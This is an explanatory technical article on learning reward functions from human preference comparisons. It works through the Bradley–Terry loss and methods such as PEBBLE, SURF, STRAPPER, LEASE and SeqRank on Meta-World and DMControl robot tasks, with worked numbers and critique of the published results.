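# Reward learning from human preferences with self-generated comparisons

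## How does an agent learn a reward from comparisons, and what can it add itself?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores each action, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total score. Somebody has to write that reward function, and for many tasks nobody quite knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise the result they want, but few could write it as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

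Preference-based reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by learning the reward function. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a function that agrees with the picks. Each pick takes a person a few seconds, and an agent can use thousands of them, so later work has looked for ways the learner can add comparisons of its own.

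Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a door. In the version of the task that most researchers use, the arm has to push into the grip area of the handle and then pull, as *Spatial Policy* (2025) describes it. At every time step, the arm reads a state (the positions of its gripper, the handle and the door) and takes an action (a small movement). A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short stretch of it, perhaps the ten steps in which the gripper nears the handle. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward model is a learned function that scores each step, used in place of a hand-written reward. If the gripper slides into the grip area in segment A and hovers above the door frame in segment B, a person who watches both will probably pick A. The two segments and that label make one comparison. The person may also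 call the pair a tie. If they decline to judge it, the program discards the pair.

People compare short segments rather than whole trajectories because this yields more comparisons for the same amount of human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. With clips of one to two seconds, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Shortening the clips to single frames did not help. The reward model learned much less from each comparison, partly because raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at.

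### The formula, and one pair in numbers

The reward model scores single steps, whereas the person judges a segment as a whole. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, connects the two. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over segment A. The model assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

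The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the odds that one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probability missed the actual label:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $(y_A, y_B)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose A, (0, 1) if the person chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

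Suppose segments A and B have ten steps each, and the reward model gives them average rewards of 0.3 and 0.2 per step. The sums are 3 and 2, a difference of 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the person chooses B. The slope of the loss determines how far the fit moves. With respect to the difference in sums, the slope is −0.27 if the person chooses A and +0.73 if the person chooses B, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction moves the fit nearly three times as far as one that confirms it.

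The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues had to normalise the learned rewards before training on them. A label also doesn't show which of the ten steps led to the preference. The model has to infer that from many comparisons whose good and bad moments differ.

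The formula also assumes too few mistakes when the difference is large. At a difference of 5, it puts the chance of a "wrong" answer below 1%, and that chance keeps shrinking as the difference grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key however large the difference is. Christiano's team therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a random guess, which keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95 and prevents a single mistake from distorting the whole fit.

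### The training loop

Many later methods build on the training loop in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021). The loop starts without human feedback, because an untrained policy moves erratically and a person comparing two clips of it would have little reason to prefer either. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent instead earns an artificial reward for novelty, equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited. The door arm learns to reach all over its workspace, and the agent stores all of this experience in a replay buffer.

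Next, the program chooses pairs of segments from that store. On the door task, it does this every 2,400 steps and asks the teacher 64 questions each time. Random pairs would work, but many would be uninformative, so the program looks for pairs on which its reward model is unsure. PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three reward models and averages their outputs to make the learned reward more stable. The program can also measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree, since they give similar predictions where the comparisons so far determine the reward well and can differ where they don't. If the models put the probability of A beating B at 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75, the variance is close to zero and the teacher's answer would add little. If they put it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, at least one of them is very wrong, and an answer will show which. Disagreement sampling draws a large batch of random pairs,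 computes this variance for each, and sends the pairs with the highest variance to the teacher.

By default, PEBBLE used entropy sampling, which picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, although many descriptions credit it with disagreement sampling, a closely related method. The two can choose different pairs. If three models all predict 0.5 for a pair, entropy is at its maximum but disagreement is zero, and the pair may simply be a tie. Lee and colleagues found both methods better than random choice on a four-legged walking task, but neither helped much on two simpler tasks. Disagreement sampling is a heuristic, and Christiano's team had already found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

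After the teacher answers, the program fits the reward models to all the comparisons collected so far. After every such update, PEBBLE rescores its entire replay buffer, a step called relabelling that gave the method part of its name. The buffer holds thousands of old steps, each with a reward assigned by some earlier version of the model. If an earlier model gave hovering near the door frame a score of 0.4 and the new one gives it −0.2, training the arm on the old rewards would still reinforce hovering.

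Finally, the policy improves on the rescored experience with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that can learn from old data. Christiano's team had used algorithms that learn only from fresh data, because these cope better with a changing reward, but they needed more experience and more labels as a result. Relabelling removed much of the need for that trade-off. On the four-legged task, relabelling alone brought a large gain, and the novelty phase added more. The arm then collects new behaviour with the improved policy, and the loop starts again.

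The repetition is necessary. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the policy moved into situations that the labelled comparisons didn't cover. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. A reward model is reliable only if its training data covers the agent's current behaviour, which is one reason a fixed set of human labels becomes less useful as the agent changes.

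### Scripted teachers and the two benchmarks

In most published experiments, a program called a scripted teacher takes the place of the person. It adds up the benchmark's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher sum. The agent receives only the teacher's choices, not the reward.

The true reward comes from two collections of simulated tasks. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening doors and drawers and pressing buttons. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), an updated edition, all of them use a single Sawyer robot arm, and the usual measure is the success rate. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), or DMControl, supplies locomotion tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes its three most popular bodies. Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, earns reward in proportion to its forward speed. Walker, also flat,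 earns reward for standing upright or for moving forward. Quadruped has four legs, and its state of 78 numbers and action of 12 tend to make it the hardest of the three. On DMControl tasks, researchers report the total true reward.

Researchers simulate the teacher partly to save time. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer. At four seconds each, the 10,000 comparisons in PEBBLE's largest budget for the door task would take about eleven hours. Lee and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times, so one line on one graph would have taken over a hundred hours of human judging. Simulation also lets researchers measure how close an agent came to the teacher's true reward function, because they know a scripted teacher's reward exactly and can't look up a person's.

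A perfect teacher is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests agents with five imperfect simulated ones. One flips its answer 10% of the time. Another samples its answer from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its choice between segments with similar total rewards is nearly random. A third is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so in a 25-step segment the first step carries about 8% of the weight of the last. The other two sensibly decline to choose in some cases. One skips pairs in which neither segment shows anything good, and the other declares a tie when the total rewards are close. On Quadruped, agents learned better with skips and ties than from a teacher that always chose. But wrong answers often did serious damage to both PEBBLE and the older method, and softening the labels as a precaution barely helped.

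Limited evidence suggests that how well results with scripted teachers carry over to people depends on the task. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. They did better on one task, because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. However, each human curve came from a single run. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of labels on seven datasets. The average score was 75.5 with human labels, against 78.6 with scripted ones. Scores for door opening were similar (85.6 against 84.0), but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, a larger drop than the "slight" one the paper describes.

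That pattern makes sense, because a hand-written reward can capture most of what a person cares about in opening a door, but walking also involves style. Lee and colleagues found that a Walker trained on DMControl's own reward reached the top score while using only one leg, and that 200 human comparisons were enough to get it walking on two. Hand-written rewards capture even less of what people care about in drone acrobatics. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that such rewards matched human judgement only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes some comparisons on ordinary benchmarks in which most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy, even though they could see both reward totals.

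Scripted teachers remain common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses them to imitate many users with different tastes, and adapts the B-Pref recipe to corrupt 16% or 28% of the labels. But a scripted teacher needs a good hand-written reward, which preference learning is meant to make unnecessary. Most of the published numbers therefore come from tasks where no one strictly needed human preferences, and they measure how well a method recovers a known reward from few labels. This is a fair test of efficiency, but much weaker evidence of whether the method would capture what a person wants.

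### Why labels are scarce, and where more can come from

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) say that a comparison carries only one bit of information and leaves out how much better the preferred segment was and whether either was any good. They therefore ask people for ratings instead. Learning from comparisons takes many of them. PEBBLE's budgets started at 2,500 comparisons for the door task and ran to 25,000 and 50,000 for two harder Meta-World tasks. At four seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take about 55 hours. In the trials where PEBBLE's authors judged the segments themselves, they made between 50 and 200 comparisons.

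Human labels are not obviously too expensive. Christiano's team estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon stop being worthwhile. But their contractors were judging one-second clips of simple games and robots. The questions also depend on what the agent is doing at the time, so somebody has to be available throughout training, and a user who wants a robot to suit her own taste has to make the comparisons herself.

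Unlabelled pairs take almost no effort to produce. A replay buffer with 1,000 segments contains nearly half a million possible pairs, and a person will label a few hundred of them. Methods that add comparisons differ in who or what labels the rest.

- The reward model can label new pairs with its own predictions, as Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, had it do wherever it was confident enough.
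- A program can extend the human labels, for instance by inferring that someone who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C, or by copying a label to a pair that closely resembles the original.
- An automatic score of the whole attempt, such as whether the door ended up open, can rank trajectories and so produce comparisons between them.
- A judge model, meaning a language or vision model, can look at two behaviours or read a description of them and say which is better.

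These methods differ in whether they bring in information from outside the learner. Suppose that the reward model ranks segments A and B the wrong way round, giving the hovering gripper a 0.73 chance of being the better one. A label taken from that prediction repeats the error, and training on it makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking. The segments may be new, but the label comes from what the model had already learned. Extending human labels adds no new judgement either, but it does add an assumption that the reward model did not make, such as that preferences are consistent or that similar-looking segments deserve similar labels. That assumption can be right where the model is wrong. An automatic score, such as one from a sensor on the door, can contradict the reward model because it doesn't depend on the learned reward, but it doesn't measure style, and somebody has to write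 it. A judge model can contradict the reward model on a much wider range of questions, but its labels reflect its own training and not the person whose preferences the agent is supposed to learn.

Outside information can be wrong. A judge or score that errs on one pair in ten loosely resembles the B-Pref teacher that flips 10% of its answers, and those flips were enough to make good algorithms perform worse on several tasks. However, the B-Pref flips were random, while a machine labeller tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of pair.

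## How can a reward model learn from its own labels?

The reward model itself is the machine labeller that needs the fewest extra resources. After it has learned from a hundred human comparisons of the door-opening arm, it can label any other pair in the replay buffer. Each label only restates a prediction the model already makes, but the agents that Park and colleagues trained this way with SURF needed far fewer human comparisons than PEBBLE agents did. The slope of the loss shows that a self-made label does little on its own, and it also shows where the rest of the gain must come from.

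### How hard a self-made label pushes

Write $d$ for the gap between the two sums, $R(A) - R(B)$, and $p$ for the predicted probability that the person prefers A. The label $y$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The cross-entropy loss for one pair then simplifies to

$$L = \log(1 + e^{d}) - y\,d$$

and its slope with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \frac{e^{d}}{1 + e^{d}} - y = p - y$$

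The slope is the prediction minus the label. Training moves the gap against the slope, by an amount proportional to the slope's size.

If the program uses the model's own probability as the label, then $y = p$, the slope is zero, and the model learns nothing. SURF therefore rounds the prediction to a hard label. A pair at 0.99 gets the label 1, which leaves a slope of −0.01. A human label on a pair at 0.5 produces a slope of 0.5 or −0.5, so it takes fifty pseudo-labels at 0.99 to match the size of that slope.

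| Predicted probability | Gap between the sums | Size of the slope from a hard pseudo-label | Pseudo-labels needed to match one human label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 500 |

A human label also has less effect once the model has learned it. If the model already gives the person's choice a probability of 0.99, the slope there is 0.01 too. Late in a round of fitting, each human label changes the model about as much as each pseudo-label does, and there are many more pseudo-labels. SURF's optimiser, Adam, probably adds to their influence. It scales each update by the recent size of the slopes, so small slopes can still change the model after the large ones have gone.

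A hard pseudo-label can't overturn the ranking of its own pair, however, because it always widens the gap in the direction it already leans.

### What unlabelled behaviour can add

A pseudo-label can help only by changing the model's predictions on other pairs, which is possible because all pairs share one model. For example, a toy reward model could compare a pair, A and B, using two inputs. The first is how much closer A's gripper is to the handle than B's, and the second is how much further A's door has swung open than B's. The human comparisons covered only the approach to the handle, so the model has a weight of 5 on the first input and 0 on the second.

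In the unlabelled behaviour, the door swings only when the gripper is at the handle, so when A leads on one input, it tends to lead on both. If both inputs equal 1, the gap is 5, the prediction is 0.993 and the pseudo-label is 1. Each training step on this pair raises the two weights by the same small amount. After a hundred steps at a learning rate of 1, the weight on the door's swing has risen from 0 to 0.43. The prediction for a pair that differs only in how far the door has swung has then risen from 0.50 to 0.60. No person labelled any such pair, and the information came from how the two features occur together in the stored behaviour.

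If the arm's elbow happened to wobble whenever the gripper reached the handle, the same arithmetic would raise the weight on wobbling just as fast, even though wobbling is useless.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and most of its theory comes from image classification. In that field, training on a model's own hard labels counts as a form of entropy minimisation, which pushes the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled data. When the model chooses the label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the larger of the two probabilities, so it falls from 0.69 at an even split to 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) identifies this quantity as one of the standard measures of entropy and points out that such methods implicitly rely on the cluster assumption, which holds that examples of one class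 lie close together, with few examples between classes. If that is true, a model that avoids being unsure about any example will correctly place the boundary between classes in the gap.

For pairs of segments, the boundary consists of ties, and near-ties are common. If a program draws both segments independently from the same store, the difference in their total true reward has its highest probability density at zero, however the rewards are distributed. So there is no reliable empty space around the boundary, like the space that might separate pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The reward model can still skip the doubtful pairs and train only on those with a large gap, which makes the confidence threshold more important here than in image classification.

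A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) notes that a neural network can reduce the entropy term simply by producing larger outputs. A reward model that doubled all its scores would turn a prediction of 0.95 into 0.997 without changing any rankings. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes how a network can also reduce the term by bending its decision boundary around a few unlabelled points, without learning anything general. Both papers report that entropy minimisation had given competitive results only in combination with other techniques.

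Training a model on its own labels is usually combined with consistency training, which alters an example in a way that shouldn't change the answer and penalises the model if its output changes. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which predicts rewards from states and actions, randomly perturbs the same input twice and penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. The slope formula shows why altering the pair matters. Suppose the model gives the original pair 0.90 and the altered pair 0.80. Using 0.90 as the label for the altered pair gives a slope of −0.10, ten times as large as the slope from a hard label when the prediction is 0.99, even though the label is an exact copy of a prediction. The model learns the designer's assumption that the alteration leaves the preference unchanged, which can be wrong.

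### SURF step by step

SURF keeps PEBBLE's training loop and changes how the reward model learns. On Window Open, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm has to slide a window, a scripted teacher labels ten pairs every 5,000 steps until it reaches the budget of 400. SURF chooses these pairs by disagreement sampling, which selects pairs on which the ensemble of reward models disagrees. For each pair it sends to the teacher, it also draws 100 unlabelled pairs at random from the replay buffer, or ten when the total budget is 1,000 or more. It then labels only the random pairs for which the reward model already predicts a preference with confidence.

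At each step of fitting, the program takes a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones. For every unlabelled pair, it computes the Bradley–Terry probability and assigns the label to whichever segment has more than 0.5. It then drops the pair unless that probability exceeds a threshold, written $\tau$. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.999 for Window Open, Cheetah and a task called Sweep Into, and to 0.99 for the rest. The four-to-one ratio allows for the many pairs that fail this test. The two kinds of label then enter one loss:

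$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(A, B, y) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \ell(A_u, B_u, \hat{y}) \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{confidence} > \tau)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for one pair, $A_u$ and $B_u$ are the unlabelled segments, and $\hat{y}$ is their pseudo-label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for pairs that pass the threshold and 0 for the others. The weight of the pseudo-labels, $\lambda$, is 1 in the main experiments. The formula averages over labelled and unlabelled pairs separately, so drawing four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one doesn't quadruple the influence of the unlabelled pairs.

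The program recomputes the pseudo-labels at every step, so a label can change as soon as the model does. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious scheme for language reward models, freezes the pseudo-labels within each round, calibrates confidence on human labels only, and restarts the model from random weights between rounds.

SURF's other component is temporal cropping. The stored segments are 60 steps long. Before computing the loss, the program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a stretch of that length from each segment in a pair, starting at a random point. The starting points can differ, but the lengths must match because the model compares summed rewards, and a longer crop would collect more. Each pair has 1,441 possible crops, which overlap heavily, and the program gives them all the pair's original label. It crops pairs with human labels the same way.

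For an unlabelled pair, the order of these operations matters because the program sets the label on the full 60-step pair but computes the loss on the cropped pair. Suppose the full segments differ by 4.6 in total predicted reward, spread evenly over the 60 steps, so that the prediction is 0.99. Cropping both to 48 steps shrinks the gap to about 3.7 and the prediction to 0.976. The label is still 1, so the size of the loss's slope rises from 0.010 to 0.024, and the pseudo-label pushes the prediction toward 1 more than twice as strongly as it would have on the full pair.

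Uneven segments produce a much larger slope. If most of A's advantage came in its last ten steps, a crop that removes them might leave a gap of −0.5. The model would then give A a probability of only 0.38, and the slope would be 0.62, larger than for a human label on an undecided pair. SURF's pseudo-labels can contradict the model's prediction only in cases like this, where they train it to detect some sign of A's advantage elsewhere in the clip. That is reasonable for a walking robot, whose gait repeats. In the door task, however, the gripper may take hold of the handle during the last ten steps, and a person shown only the cropped clips might well prefer B.

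### What SURF achieved

With 400 comparisons on Window Open, SURF did as well as soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward, while PEBBLE did much worse. Park and colleagues report about 100% success for SURF and about 50% for PEBBLE on a manipulation task with a few hundred comparisons. They also note that PEBBLE needed 2,500 comparisons to match SURF's performance on Window Open, roughly six times as many. At four seconds per answer, SURF would reduce the judging time from nearly three hours to 27 minutes. However, the figure of 2,500 comes from PEBBLE's own paper, so the sixfold saving compares runs from two different sets of experiments. The comparison at 400 is cleaner because both methods had the same number of labels.

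SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks tested, and on four of them it matched training on the true reward. It also outperformed PEBBLE on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 100 or 1,000 comparisons. On Walker, 200 comparisons were enough to match training on the true reward when the agent saw only camera images. For images, SURF relied less on pseudo-labels, using one unlabelled pair per labelled pair and, on Walker and Quadruped, a pseudo-label weight of 0.1. All of these results are averages over five runs with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

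The team tested pseudo-labels and cropping separately and together by adding them to PEBBLE on Walker with 100 comparisons. Pseudo-labels alone brought a large improvement in both learning speed and final performance. That is surprising for labels with slopes of 0.01 or less, and it suggests that the effect on other pairs and the rescaling by the optimiser matter. Cropping alone also helped, and the two together did best. The same pattern appeared on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on Hammer, where the arm drives in a nail, with 10,000. Part of SURF's gain therefore doesn't depend on self-labelling, since cropping a human-labelled pair makes more use of a person's judgement.

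On Walker, multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping the segments, and adding random noise made performance worse. Neither improved performance further when combined with cropping. The amount cropped made little difference until it became very large.

The team also varied SURF's settings, again on Walker with 100 comparisons:

- Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.95 did worse. The authors point out that a choice between two options may need a higher threshold than the 0.95 common in image classification.
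- Ratios of one, two and four unlabelled pairs per labelled pair all worked. At seven, performance dropped slightly, which they attribute to the model overfitting the unlabelled data.
- The weight $\lambda$ mattered most. They tried values from 0.1 to 2 and concluded that tuning it would improve on the value of 1 from the main experiments.

The threshold result fits the slope formula. A pair that barely passes at 0.95 has a slope five times as large as one that barely passes at 0.99, and its label is also more likely to be wrong. But one task with one budget is limited evidence that a method is robust, and the paper used a different threshold on three of its tasks.

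### When similar segments deserve opposite labels

Cropping and random scaling both assume that a small change to a segment doesn't change the preference. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that this assumption often fails in preference learning, a problem they call the similarity trap. For example, a person might compare three clips of a self-driving car. In the first, the car drives straight. In the second, it weaves but avoids everyone. The third is nearly identical to the first, except that at one moment the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. The person would prefer the first clip to the second and the second to the third, so the pairs (first, second) and (third, second) should get opposite labels even though they look almost the same.

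This matters because self-training theory assumes that similar examples share a label. One analysis of image classifiers, which Kang and colleagues build on, shows that a model can correct many of its own wrong pseudo-labels if each class is well connected and neighbouring examples almost never belong to different classes. Pairs like those with the car break the second condition. Consistency training then pulls together predictions that should be far apart, and the model becomes less sure of both. A half-trained model may also label the first and third clips a tie. A new model trained on that label is even less likely to detect the pedestrian.

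Kang and colleagues compared four ways of adding unlabelled pairs to PEBBLE: plain pseudo-labelling with a threshold and three forms of consistency training. On Walker and Quadruped, all four improved on PEBBLE, and the consistency methods matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling. On Window Open and Button Press, the three consistency methods did poorly. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the precision needed to handle objects, since a slightly misplaced gripper can ruin an attempt while a slightly altered stride rarely matters.

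Their evidence for that explanation is indirect. They altered the segments by scaling the states by at most half a percent, a much smaller change than failing to avoid a pedestrian. They also measured how well the agents performed, not how often such a change would reverse the teacher's choice. Cropping changes a segment far more, yet it helped on Window Open in SURF's experiments. The trap is logically plausible, but these results don't show how often it occurs on these tasks.

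STRAPPER addresses this by changing the loss. As in other self-training, an old model labels the unlabelled pairs, and a new model learns from those labels and the human ones. The old model's labels are the probabilities it predicts on slightly altered segments, so the new model can still learn something from them. STRAPPER then subtracts a second term from the loss, called peer regularisation. This term is the loss between the new model's prediction for one random pair and the label of a different random pair, so subtracting it trains the model to disagree with that label. Because the label carries no information about the first pair, a model that agrees with it has presumably learned a general habit, such as hedging.

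The formula has a stronger effect than that description suggests. Write $y$ for the pair's own label and $y'$ for the borrowed one. With the loss in the form given earlier, the terms in $\log(1+e^d)$ cancel:

$$\left[\log(1+e^{d}) - y\,d\right] - \left[\log(1+e^{d}) - y'd\right] = (y' - y)\,d$$

The slope is now $y' - y$, which doesn't depend on the prediction. If the two orders of a pair are equally common, the borrowed labels average 0.5, so the average slope is $0.5 - y$. For a pair whose label is 0.99, the average slope has size 0.49, however large the reward gap becomes. Under the ordinary loss, a hard label on a pair predicted at 0.99 gave a slope of size 0.01. Peer regularisation thus prevents the shrinking of the slope that makes pseudo-labels weak, but it strengthens wrong labels exactly as much as right ones. Only a cap on the size of the rewards then stops the gap from growing.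 Kang and colleagues cite a theorem with a compatible conclusion, that the best solution under this loss is always fully confident.

When both methods used cropping, STRAPPER matched or outperformed SURF on four manipulation tasks: Window Open, Button Press, Drawer Open and Door Open. Adding peer regularisation lowered performance on Walker and Quadruped. The STRAPPER paper suggests that similar segments of walking rarely deserve opposite labels, and that the regularisation left the agent exploring too little. Each curve is the average of three runs with a scripted teacher.

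On Walker, STRAPPER also held up better than PEBBLE and the other self-training methods as simulated teachers made more mistakes. Peer regularisation comes from research on learning with noisy labels, so one would hope for this advantage. But it contrasts with the drop in performance on the same task with a perfect teacher. A user would need to know in advance whether the task is delicate or the labels are noisy, and three runs per setting are too few to establish a rule.

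### Filtering the labels more strictly

SURF selects pseudo-labels by predicted probability alone. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also requires the reward models in its ensemble to agree. It accepts a pair only if their average probability is above 0.85 for locomotion or 0.95 for manipulation, and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08. If three models give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the pair passes. If they give 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75, the average of 0.91 still passes the locomotion threshold, but *LEASE* rejects the pair because the standard deviation is 0.11.

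LEASE works offline, so the agent learns from a fixed store of past behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. To get new segments, Liu and colleagues train a second model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and let the policy act inside it. The reward model then labels pairs of the resulting trajectories. It starts from only the first 100 comparisons in a set of 2,000 from earlier research. For the running, hopping and walking tasks, people labelled those comparisons rather than a scripted teacher.

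The paper also reports how many labels were correct on three tasks with a simulated robot hand. With both tests, 87.4% of the pseudo-labels agreed with the true preference, compared with 86.0% with the confidence test alone, 85.1% with the agreement test alone, and 85.4% with no test. The two-point gain from using both tests is modest for so much filtering, and smaller than the gains of 2.8% to 6.9% that the paper's text reports from the same table. If 87.4% describes the accepted labels, the model was also overconfident. The confidence threshold on these tasks was 0.95, so at most one label in twenty should have been wrong, but about one in eight was.

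Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the reward model's error that shows what such mistakes cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l + N_u)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, $\Omega$ is the largest loss a single pair can produce, and $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how flexible the reward model is. $N_l$ and $N_u$ count the labelled and unlabelled pairs. More pseudo-labels shrink the last term, and wrong ones enlarge the second. Take 100 human labels, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and an $\Omega$ of 3. Adding 10,000 pseudo-labels cuts the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 12.6% of them are wrong, the second term adds 0.38, which cancels the saving. A bound of this kind only limits the error from above, so real training may go better, but it does explain why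 piling up more labels of the same quality eventually stops helping.

A reward model trained on its own unfiltered labels as well as 100 human labels tracked the true reward less closely than one trained on the human labels alone. With the filter, it tracked the true reward more closely than that baseline, but the effect on the trained policies was uneven. Policies were scored on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With one offline algorithm, adding the filtered labels raised the average score on the six locomotion datasets from 59.4 to 64.4, almost the 64.5 reached with the full 2,000 human labels. About two thirds of that gain came from a single walking dataset, whose score varied widely over the three runs. With a second algorithm, the average rose only from 65.2 to 66.4, compared with 77.9 for 2,000 human labels.

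In two of the datasets behind that second average, extra human labels helped far more than pseudo-labels. On a hopping dataset, going from 100 to 2,000 human labels raised the score from 56.0 to 94.3, while adding pseudo-labels instead left it at 55.9. On a running dataset, the extra human labels raised the score from 59.1 to 91.0, and the pseudo-labels raised it to 60.2. In both cases the model had more to learn about what people preferred, but its own labels supplied almost none of it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in those datasets, which also narrows the range of the imagined segments.

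A stricter filter can only choose among labels that the reward model produces. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts from ten labelled pairs and, unlike SURF, derives its pseudo-labels from similarities between video clips rather than from the reward model.

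## How can human labels be extended to new pairs by ranking or similarity?

A program can label pairs that a person never saw by chaining the person's answers into a ranking or by copying them to pairs of similar segments. Neither method uses the reward model, so the new labels can contradict its predictions. SURF's labels could do so only when cropping changed the pair.

### Sorting segments instead of pairing them at random

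Two hundred comparisons between randomly drawn segments usually involve about four hundred different segments, so hardly any two comparisons share a segment and almost no labels for new pairs can be inferred. Ranking methods need comparisons that share segments, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that they therefore need control over which pairs the annotator judges.

The most thorough way is to sort the segments by binary insertion. The program keeps a ranked list and asks the person to compare each new segment with the one in the middle. If the new segment wins, the person next compares it with the middle of the upper half, and so on until only one position remains. Adding a tenth segment to a list of nine takes at most four answers. Building the whole list of ten takes at most 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 25 answers and yields 45 ordered pairs, or at least 1.8 per answer. Longer lists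 yield more pairs per answer. A list of 100 segments takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 pairs, or at least 8.6 per answer.

A reward model that fits the answers "A over B" and "B over C" already ranks A above C, because the two gaps add up. Adding the implied pairs still changes how strongly training pushes each segment's score. Suppose the model starts with equal scores for all ten segments, so every prediction is 0.5 and every label has a slope of size 0.5. In independent pairs, each segment appears once and gets a push of 0.5 up or down, whether it was excellent or only slightly better than its partner. In the full ranking, the best segment wins nine pairs and gets a push of 4.5, the runner-up wins eight and loses one for a push of 3.5, and the pushes fall in equal steps to −4.5 for the worst. The model therefore learns something about how far apart two segments are, which a single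 comparison can't show.

### One answer per new segment

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed SeqRank, which needs less human labeling because a person makes only one comparison for each new segment. They compare it with the previous segment in the sequential form, or with the best segment so far in the root form.

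The paper illustrates both forms with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Each form uses nine questions. The sequential form can chain answers only while the rewards keep rising or keep falling, as in 8, 6, 4, 3, and produces 15 pairs. The root form produces 26, because when the segment worth 9 beats the one worth 8, it also beats every segment that 8 had beaten. Both totals are above the average over all orders, which is about 12 pairs for the sequential form and about 14 for the root form. With many segments, the average yields approach 1.39 and 2 pairs per answer, respectively.

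Hwang and colleagues tested both forms with a scripted teacher and ten runs per task. On six Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 65.7% with independent pairs, 66.5% with the sequential form and 82.1% with the root form. On five DMControl tasks, the root form raised the total reward by 29%, although nearly two thirds of that gain came from Quadruped, where results varied widely between runs. The sequential form's extra pairs made almost no difference on Meta-World, which suggests that part of the root form's advantage comes from always including a good segment in its questions, not only from the pairs it infers.

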